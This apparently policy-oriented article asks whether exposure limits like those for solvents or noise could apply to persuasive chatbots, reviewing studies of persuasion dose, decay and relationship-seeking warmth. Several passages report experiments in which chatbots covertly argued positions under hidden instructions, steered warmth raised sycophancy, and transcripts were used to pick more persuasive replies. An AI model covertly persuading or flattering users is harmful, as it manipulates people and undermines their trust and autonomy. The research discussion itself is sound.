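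The last two columns show why such weights would be unreliable. Instructing GPT-5 to supply facts nearly halved its effect, a bigger change than replacing Claude with Grok. The same instruction also reduced the effect of an older OpenAI model in the first experiment. Anyone who builds a service on a model can change its instructions, so the weight would have to be assigned to the whole service rather than the model.

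Developers can also change how persuasive a model is when they update it. In the *Levers* experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76 points, though the two differed only in the later stages of training. That gap is larger than the researchers would expect from ten times as much computing power. A regulator would therefore have to retest a chatbot after every update, unlike a chemical such as benzene, whose toxicity doesn't change.

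Chen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that claims work as a unit for every model. They had GPT-5.2 rate, from 1 to 5, how prominent each of ten strategies was in 4,790 conversations. Opinions changed no more in conversations where sources and numbers were more prominent. They changed considerably more in conversations where the chatbot suggested concrete actions, such as calling a representative, and less where it rebutted the person directly.

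This does not directly contradict the *Levers* results. Rating how prominent the evidence is and counting claims measure different things, and a chatbot may cite more evidence to people who resist it, which would hide any persuasive effect of the evidence. But a regulator would want a unit that predicts persuasion for every model, and so far the number of claims has predicted it only in some studies.

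Researchers who can adjust a model's internal workings can also use the steering multiplier as a unit of dose. It sets how strongly the model shows a trait such as relationship-seeking, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's output reaches people.

### Receiving an argument and accepting it

All the conversation experiments above presented an argument to people who had agreed to take part. Outside an experiment, a person must receive a political message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. An exposure limit acts on whether people receive a message, while a model's potency matters for whether they accept it.

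The basic income experiment measured both. Assignment to covert persuasion raised the share of people who met the chatbot's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. It moved the average opinion of the whole group by 0.034 standard deviations, so the effect on the people who met the argument because of it was about 0.068:

effect on the group (0.034) ≈ share who received the argument (0.51) × effect on those who received it (0.068)

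One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the covert effect. Some people in the covert condition never received the argument, but that explains only a factor of two. Among those who did receive it, the effect was still about a fifth of that from the open conversation, perhaps because the argument came up only briefly in a conversation about something else and some of its effect had worn off by the final survey.

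Across a population, differences in exposure usually matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The strongest model in the November 2025 comparison was only 1.6 times as persuasive as the weakest.

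Reaching people also costs money. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods would be much easier to expand. The models in their experiments were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. By August 2025, newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements, which would lower the cost per voter but would not make people more willing to start a conversation with a chatbot.

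Most conversations with chatbots are not about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in early autumn. Elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, accounted for 5.75%. Only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

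Exposure rises sharply near an election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, around ten times the share a few weeks earlier. A monthly average would hide that peak, so a limit on political persuasion would need some equivalent of the occupational short-term limit.

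The share of conversations that touch on a subject varies almost as much by subject as by date. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

These figures are shares of conversations, so they do not show how political talk is spread among people. At the average rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. A few people probably discuss elections far more often, and many never do. A single conversation can also matter a great deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Claude advised an undecided voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Most users look for information rather than a recommendation, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help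 choosing when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure.

Claude's users also don't represent the general population. In three surveys in March and April 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that between 3.0% and 4.4% of US adults had used Claude in the previous week.

### Monitoring one person's exposure

Chatbot companies can already search their logs for political content. Anthropic has a tool called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude answers a fixed set of researcher-written questions about each conversation in a sample. The answers can describe a population, but to enforce a personal limit, a company would have to classify every conversation a person has and keep a running total.

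Automated counts of claims are good enough for research but perhaps not for a legal limit. In the *Levers* experiments, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, across 198 messages from a single model. The American benzene rule sets a margin of error for air measurements. A correlation can't show whether a counter meets that kind of standard, because a counter that always doubled the true count would still correlate perfectly with it.

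Classifiers can also flag persuasive passages during a conversation. In the basic income experiment, a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked whether each covert mention of basic income fitted naturally into the reply. If a mention in the closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. A regulator could use the same method to remove or count persuasion, but this classifier had an easier task because its topic was fixed in advance. A general classifier would have to detect persuasion on any subject and distinguish it from an honest answer.

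The alternative to measuring the output is to survey users' views at regular intervals. This requires no weights for different models and no theory of which sentences persuade. However, surveys measure the response rather than the dose, much as a hearing test measures damage rather than noise. They also pick up the effects of news, friends and second thoughts. Experimenters remove those influences by comparing group averages, which nobody can do for a single user.

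The method is imprecise even with large groups. Velez and colleagues asked more than 2,300 people one question about basic income every week, and they could distinguish an effect from chance only if it exceeded roughly 0.04 standard deviations.

Asking people whether a chatbot is persuading them would not help much either. Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how persuasive it is. People in the covert persuasion group rated their chatbot as more likely to be trying to persuade them, but only by 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

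A worker can wear a noise dosimeter, which adds up the sound from every machine nearby. A chatbot company's log covers only its own chatbot, so a person who reached the limit on one service could continue on another. To get a complete total, companies would have to share records under a common identity, or the person's phone or computer would have to track the dose. People can already carry some information between chatbots. Velez and colleagues asked recruits who used other chatbots to bring a document in which their usual chatbot summarised their preferences. A similar document could hold a running dose, though a user could edit it or leave it behind.

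Any such record would be far more revealing than a dosimeter's, which contains only sound levels. A persuasion meter has to process people's words, and its record would show which political subjects a person raised, when, and perhaps how their opinions changed. People might avoid asking about a sensitive subject if they knew the question would be recorded.

The record could also help someone build a more persuasive AI. The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most transcripts from the expert-human experiments, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts marked with changes in opinion could train persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues had already used conversations this way in the *Levers* experiments, training a model on 56,283 of them to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most. Choosing replies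 this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A regulator that combined chat logs with repeated opinion surveys would collect the same kind of data. It could reduce the danger by keeping only the totals and deleting the text, but then a user or company could not check a reading they disputed.

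## How the response changes with the dose

An exposure limit protects people only if a smaller dose does less harm. Occupational hygienists can usually assume this for solvents and noise, but it is less certain for AI. In what is probably the closest chatbot equivalent of a toxicologist's dose study, a medium dose had a larger effect than a high one.

### Four possible curves

A dose-response curve can be linear or have a threshold, but it can also be saturating, climbing steeply at first and then flattening, or it can rise to a peak and then fall. The table gives an imaginary example of each shape, scaled so that a dose of 8 units has an effect of 20. The last two columns give the effect when a cap lowers that dose to 5 units or to 2.

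| Curve | Effect of dose d | Effect at 8 | Capped at 5 | Capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5(d − 4) above a dose of 4, otherwise 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Linear | 2.5d | 20 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Saturating | 24d / (d + 1.6) | 20 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| Rising then falling | 1.25d(10 − d) | 20 | 31.3 | 20 |

A threshold gives the regulator an obvious place to set the limit, since any cap at or below 4 units prevents all the harm. On the linear curve, each unit removed prevents the same amount of harm, so there is no obvious place to set the limit.

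If the curve saturates, a cap has to be very strict to make much difference. Removing three of the eight units reduces the effect by only 9%. A cap per person can even backfire if it leads a persuader to spread the same number of messages over more people, because the first few messages each person receives produce most of the effect.

If the curve rises and then falls, the cap of 5 increases the effect by more than half, and the cap of 2 leaves it the same as with no cap. A regulator who did not know the shape of the curve could do harm with a limit that looked cautious.

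The curve's shape also matters for time-weighted averages. Someone who alternates between 8 units and none has the same average dose as someone who gets a steady 4. On the linear curve, their average effects are also equal. On the saturating curve, the average effect is 17.1 for the steady dose and 10 for the alternating one.

### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot acted as if it sought a relationship with its users, and followed those users for a month. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings Meta has made public, because their method requires changing those workings directly.

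As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At 0 the model is ordinary Llama. At +1 its replies are warmest, with jokes, simulated emotion, talk about itself and claims of personal experience. At −1 the researchers subtract the vector, and the replies become cold and formal.

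To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of example messages, each with a warm reply and a cold reply. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

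In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different values of λ. Perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. If the replies had become less coherent, that alone might have explained why people disliked the highest dose in the main study.

Raising the dose of warmth also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The main trial used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but people who received more warmth probably also received more agreement.

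### The four-week trial

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot, with multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed their emotional wellbeing or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end of the trial.

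In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session with one of the five versions, then answered questions again after a month without further contact.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1) in the four-week trial. Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference | Shape of the curve | Change over the month |
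|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Peak near +0.5 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Peak near +0.5 | Rose, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Peak near +0.5 | Fell, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Peak near +0.5 | Measured only at the start and end |
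| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Peak near +0.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 | Straight line | Measured only at the end |

People found the warmest version less appealing than the moderately warm one and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1. A no-effect level similarly depends on which doses a laboratory tested.

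Warmth did not make the chatbot seem more helpful; the difference of 0.2 points was indistinguishable from zero. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, perhaps because relationship-seeking versions already seemed personalised without it.

### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction, in which a person wants something more while enjoying it less. They measured liking by asking participants how likeable and engaging each conversation was, and wanting with a single weekly question about how sad they felt that the week's conversations had finished.

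The average results fit the pattern, though the effects were modest. Relationship-seeking versions became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, while relationship-avoiding ones became more engaging by 0.19. The second change accounts for more than half of the narrowing between them. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Their month of paid work, at £12 an hour, was also about to end, which could explain part of the overall rise but not the difference between versions.

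At the end, the researchers offered everyone a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot on their own unpaid time. The 44% who accepted had reported much more sadness than those who declined. Moderately warm versions drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version drew many too, so the goodbye rate did not differ significantly on average between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

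The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down:

- 45.2% liked the chatbot more and wanted it more.
- 18.1% liked it less and wanted it less.
- 13.8% liked it more without wanting it more.
- 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which the paper calls a dependency profile.

The 23% figure on its own is poor evidence that a chatbot makes a quarter of its users dependent. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts as fitting the profile. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both by chance, which is more than the 23% who did.

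The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must receive an exposure for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who had relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one more person fitted the profile. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, that implies that about 25% of people fitted the profile with relationship-seeking AI and about 21% with relationship-avoiding AI. The figure was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversations compared with people who had neither, with roughly 27% fitting the profile against 18%.

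The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an increase. The result for relationship-seeking AI alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline in an ordinary two-sided test, but the combined result (p = 0.002) is much stronger.

"Dependency" is also a strong word for what the questionnaire measured. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people form connections that matter to them, but that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

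### Wellbeing and beliefs about consciousness

Participants felt 2.5 points better immediately after talking to relationship-seeking AI than after talking to relationship-avoiding AI, but this advantage shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on standard questionnaire measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

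A month of emotional conversations left people in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than a month of policy conversations. To check whether the emotional conversations had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. The emotional group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

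That explanation rests on a comparison between the two trials, which was not randomised. People were randomly assigned a chatbot and topic within each trial, but they were not randomly assigned to a trial. Nobody in the four-week trial was assigned to go without AI, so the experiment lacks the unexposed group that a toxicologist would normally include. The same weakness affects the finding that people were more likely to say goodbye after a month than after a single session, but not the dose-response curves or the numbers needed to harm.

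Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version also raised participants' belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 points compared with a relationship-avoiding one, though most still thought it is not. In the single-session trial the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues infer that the belief needs repeated exposure to develop. But the single-session group answered a month after its conversation, while the other group answered at the end of its last week, so one session may have had an effect that wore off.

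### A cap on the far side of the peak

Suppose a regulator worried about attachment capped relationship-seeking at +0.5. A company whose chatbot was at +1 would have to make it less effusive, and users would probably then find it more engaging and become more attached to it. To reduce their attachment, the cap would have to be below the dose on the rising side of the curve that produces as much attachment as +1 does. The paper does not estimate that dose.

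Most chatbots on the market are already on the rising side of the curve. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased each year. The median model from 2025 matched a multiplier of 0.28. A cap of +0.5 would not restrict such a model and would even allow its developer to raise it to the peak. Since users like that setting best, the developer would have a commercial reason to do so.

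The same cap could look protective or harmful depending on which outcome is measured. Belief that AI is conscious rose linearly with the dose, so lowering a chatbot from +1 to +0.5 should weaken that belief but strengthen attachment.

The curve may not hold outside the trial. Participants did not choose their chatbot, and people who seek out a very warm companion app may enjoy what the average participant disliked. Participants were also paid to keep to a fixed schedule. Ordinary users can leave a chatbot they find cloying and spend hours with one they like, so the moderate setting might produce more attachment in ordinary use than in the trial.

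The trial also provides little evidence about time limits, because it varied the chatbot's warmth while keeping the schedule fixed. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested time more directly by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break modestly reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and people spent more time socialising, partly because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from the AI.

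This is good evidence that less exposure can mean less harm, but it compares only two amounts of exposure, which could fit almost any of the curves. Two weeks after people went back to AI, the estimated difference in loneliness was somewhat larger (β = −0.16), whereas a simple dose-response curve would predict a smaller one. The harm also seems to come from AI use displacing human company. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so warmth and persuasion are unlikely causes.

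### Repeating a message

Psychologists have studied doses of argument for much longer, usually measuring the dose as the number of times a message is repeated. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had people listen to a persuasive message one, three or five times in succession. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell. According to *Repeated Messages*, a summary of their paper, how far people's attitudes moved was related to their thoughts about the message but had almost no relation to the number of arguments they could remember. Negative thoughts became rarer at first, as people had time to see the merits of the arguments, and then more common as they grew bored or irritated.

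In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) found that repetition made people think harder when the topic mattered to them personally, which increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. When the topic mattered little to them, repetition reduced that advantage. A cap on repetition could therefore protect people from weak arguments about distant issues, but also deprive them of a chance to reconsider arguments about their own lives.

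Belief in factual claims follows a different curve. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, measured how this effect grows with repetition. In the larger of their two experiments, 57 people read trivia such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, seeing some statements once and others up to 27 times. A week later they rated the truthfulness of those statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

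| Times shown a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The ratings fitted a logarithmic curve better than a straight line, so each further showing added less than the one before. A single showing produced half of the total rise, and nine produced 93% of it. If a regulator capped a claim at nine showings, someone who would otherwise have seen it 27 times would believe it almost as firmly, and even a cap of one would leave half the effect. Showing a claim once to each of 27 people would raise their ratings by 16.7 points in total, compared with 1.2 points for showing it 27 times to one person.

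All the statements in that experiment were true, but *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024) reviews evidence that repetition also raises belief in fake headlines, conspiracy theories and claims that contradict what people already know. Removing a false claim would therefore reduce false belief, one of the more defensible endpoints for a limit on persuasion, far more than limiting how often people encounter the claim.

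More exposure may start to reduce the effect when people notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect a persuasion attempt and trust the speaker less, which offset some of the gain. In analyses that pool many studies, attitudes to an advertisement peak at about ten exposures, and liking for something neutral and unfamiliar peaks at about 62.

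These are averages, and individuals can respond in opposite ways. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which repeating highly implausible statements made them seem more true to 53% of people, made no difference for 19% and made them seem less true to 28%.

### The missing curve for AI arguments

A chatbot can make the same case with new examples each time and respond to objections, which might delay the boredom that Cacioppo and Petty observed. Their curve may therefore be a poor guide to conversations with AI.

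The limited evidence from AI experiments suggests that the effect grows more slowly as the dose rises. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the AI to human speed and length removed about two thirds of its factual claims but reduced its effect by less than a third. If the claims account for the whole effect, the remaining claims moved opinion by about 0.8 points each on average, while the removed claims had added less than 0.2 points each.

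That comparison covers only single conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026), which introduces a dataset of more than 30,000 human-AI conversation turns over several sessions, notes that studies of AI persuasion often measure only the immediate effect of one exposure. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is an exception, but its doses were too small and too similar to reveal a dose-response curve.

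Kirk and colleagues may already have some of the missing data. In their political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy, and participants reported their support for it before and after. Each week, participants also discussed with the chatbot whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers are reserving those results for a separate paper, which could show whether the level of warmth that makes people most attached to a chatbot also makes them easiest to persuade.

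## How influence builds up and fades

A limit on total exposure over a month or a working life assumes that separate doses add up and that the body clears them at a known rate. Toxicologists describe clearance by a half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of a dose. A solvent that leaves the blood within hours hardly builds up from one shift to the next, whereas lead stays in bone for years. A regulator who wanted to cap persuasive AI output per month would need to know whether a change of opinion fades quickly, like the solvent, or lasts, like lead.

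### A model of repeated doses

In the simplest model, each conversation adds the same amount to whatever remains of the earlier ones. Suppose one conversation moves a person's opinion by e points, and a share r of any shift survives until the next conversation. Just after the nth conversation, the total shift is

total = e × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As the conversations continue, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at e / (1 − r). At that point, each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

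The *Levers* experiments provide an estimate of r. A month after people had talked with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues asked for their views again. In one set of conversations 36% of the original effect remained, and in another 42%. If the effect fades exponentially, meaning that it loses the same share every day, the half-life is

30 days × ln 2 / −ln(0.36) ≈ 20 days, or 30 days × ln 2 / −ln(0.42) ≈ 24 days.

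With those half-lives, 79% to 82% of a shift remains after a week. If someone had one such conversation every week, the accumulated shift would therefore level off at 4.7 to 5.5 times the effect of a single conversation, and would be most of the way to that level after two months.

The total effect depends heavily on how often the conversations happen. With a half-life of 22 days, monthly conversations would level off at 1.6 times the effect of a single conversation, and daily conversations at 32 times. One conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, so daily conversations would in theory move a person 320 points, which is more than the 100-point scale allows.

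That absurd result shows why these multiples are best treated as upper bounds. In the model, the thirtieth conversation persuades as much as the first, but someone who has already been persuaded has less left to change. In the *Levers* experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Repeated arguments also lose their novelty. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), which tracked opinions turn by turn through long conversations with language models, reports that people changed position less often as the conversations went on and mostly kept the same position after about 20 turns.

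Even so, if influence fades slowly, a daily limit would do little to prevent build-up. With a half-life of 22 days, about 97% of one day's persuasive effect would remain the next day. A daily cap could prevent one very long session, but a person who stayed just under it every day would still accumulate most of the effect.

### Fading that slows down

The half-life of about three weeks assumes exponential decay, and the longest follow-up of AI persuasion contradicts that assumption. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recontacted its participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months). About 69% of those who had discussed political issues rated those issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable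 from zero.

The drop from 12.9 to 1.9 points is large, but a half-life of 20 to 24 days would have left no more than 0.002 points after ten months. Even if everyone had answered after five months, it would have left less than 0.2 points, which is below the bottom of the interval. An exponential curve through the two measurements has a half-life of about 15 weeks. At that rate, the effect of weekly conversations would level off at more than 20 times the effect of one.

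The two studies used different models and mostly different issues, and the researchers had not preregistered the later follow-up, so some of the discrepancy may come from the comparison itself. More likely, persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly, as memories often do. Most of a shift might disappear within weeks while a small part lasts much longer.

The table compares two versions of the accumulation model. In the first, the whole shift fades with a half-life of 22 days. In the second, 14% of each shift is permanent and the rest fades with a half-life of 17 days. Both versions leave 39% of a shift after a month. The table's figures are multiples of the effect of one conversation.

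| Weekly conversations so far | Whole shift fades | 14% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 26 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 52 | 5.1 | 10.7 |

An eight-week experiment could not distinguish these versions, but after a year one total is twice the other. If the whole shift fades, a monthly limit would control the build-up. If part of it is permanent, only people's diminishing response limits the total, and a regulator would have to count exposure over years. A follow-up at ten months cannot show whether the remaining 1.9 points are permanent or just slow to fade.

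Some of the early drop may also come from how people answer surveys rather than from fading influence. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* discusses two reasons why an effect might shrink between surveys. People may forget the information, or they may initially give the answer they think the researchers want and stop once that pressure has passed. In the second case, the real shift was smaller than the first measurement suggested and has faded more slowly. An effect that remains after several months is harder to attribute to a wish to please the researchers.

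### Comparing persistence across studies

The most detailed series of measurements comes from a preliminary experiment by Velez and colleagues. In July 2026 they paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with one of two randomly assigned chatbots. One chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, while the other gave a balanced account. They measured attitudes during the pilot and six more times after removing the instructions.

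| Weeks after first measurement | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect (standard deviations) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Prediction from a 22-day half-life | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Most of the measurements lie a little above the prediction, as they would if fading slowed down. But each has a margin of error of about 0.08, so they also fit simple exponential decay.

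In the pilot, the one-sided chatbot's effect on one belief lasted longer than the rest. People who had used the chatbot agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and about 0.10 eight weeks later, when the effects on most other attitudes had faded much further. If beliefs about what experts think fade more slowly than opinions, a limit meant to prevent false beliefs would need a longer accounting period than one meant to prevent opinion change. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had not preregistered the pilot and the difference was no longer significant at nine weeks.

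Effects on behaviour may disappear sooner. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and detected no remaining effect on their donations.

Two shorter studies appear to show persuasion that does not fade, but the first is also consistent with the fading in the *Levers* experiments. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports on 400 people, some of whom had a conversation with an AI meant to make them more willing to admit they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both immediately and 14 days later, but the 95% interval for the change between the two surveys runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.09. A 22-day half-life would have produced a loss of about 0.07,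 which is within that interval.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an index of how far people had moved towards a chatbot's moral position rose from 0.087 right after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index rose in the control condition too, so the difference between the conditions grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 50 participants, that growth could easily be due to chance.

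In somewhat longer follow-ups, part of the effect also lasted at least a month. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for more generous treatment of undocumented immigrants, and could still detect the effect in 3,412 people five weeks later. They found no difference between the effects of chatbot and human persuasion at either point.

The effect of political advertising seems to fade much faster. Washington Monthly (2012) describes a randomised experiment during Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. A heavy week of television advertising raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 points, but a week later the effect was −0.17 points. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers who test how long the effects of mass communication last typically find rapid decay. The evidence on partisan news is more mixed. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues,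 2025) reports that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week.

A regulator therefore could not apply a half-life from advertising to chatbots. An advertisement lasts 30 seconds, while the AI conversations that had lasting effects took several minutes and required people to write replies. The effect of a brief chatbot remark might fade more like that of an advertisement.

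### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These follow-ups all measured what remained after a single conversation or a pilot of about a week. Velez and colleagues tested accumulation more directly in their experiment on universal basic income, which gave people small doses over two months of fairly ordinary chatbot use.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, of whom 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instruction to promote or oppose basic income. Participants were paid to do weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would know the chatbot before the persuasion began. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

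- 1,422 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of basic income for eight weeks.
- 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot throughout.
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation, as part of the final survey, in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Under the covert instruction, the chatbot was to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then explain basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it connects to many everyday topics. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

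In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income twice, before and after a short conversation with a separate chatbot. The researchers used the first answers to measure the covert effect and the second to measure the effect of open persuasion. For everyone outside the open persuasion group, the conversation was about autumn.

| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
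|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Increase in seeing the chatbot as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in seeing the chatbot as biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

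The covert effect was statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), though the two-sided 95% interval just reaches zero.

Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert effect built up. In seven weekly surveys, the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear upward trend. Opinions also moved no further in the group that had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the least exposed group.

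These results are weaker evidence against accumulation than they may seem. The weekly surveys could not reliably detect an effect as small as the final one. Even the most exposed group averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so it had little exposure to accumulate.

The effect of a covert remark may fade within days, according to a later analysis. Among the 24% of people who had discussed a suitable topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. It was 0.059 among those who had done so within seven days, and 0.034 overall. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and people who had just been discussing money or work may have differed from the others in other respects. If the pattern is real, a regulator would need a different half-life for passing remarks than for full conversations.

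The covert instruction also made people slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and less inclined to keep using it (by 0.14 points). But they did not trust it any less, and they used it just as much. A company that persuaded its users covertly might eventually lose some of them, but their behaviour did not show this within eight weeks.

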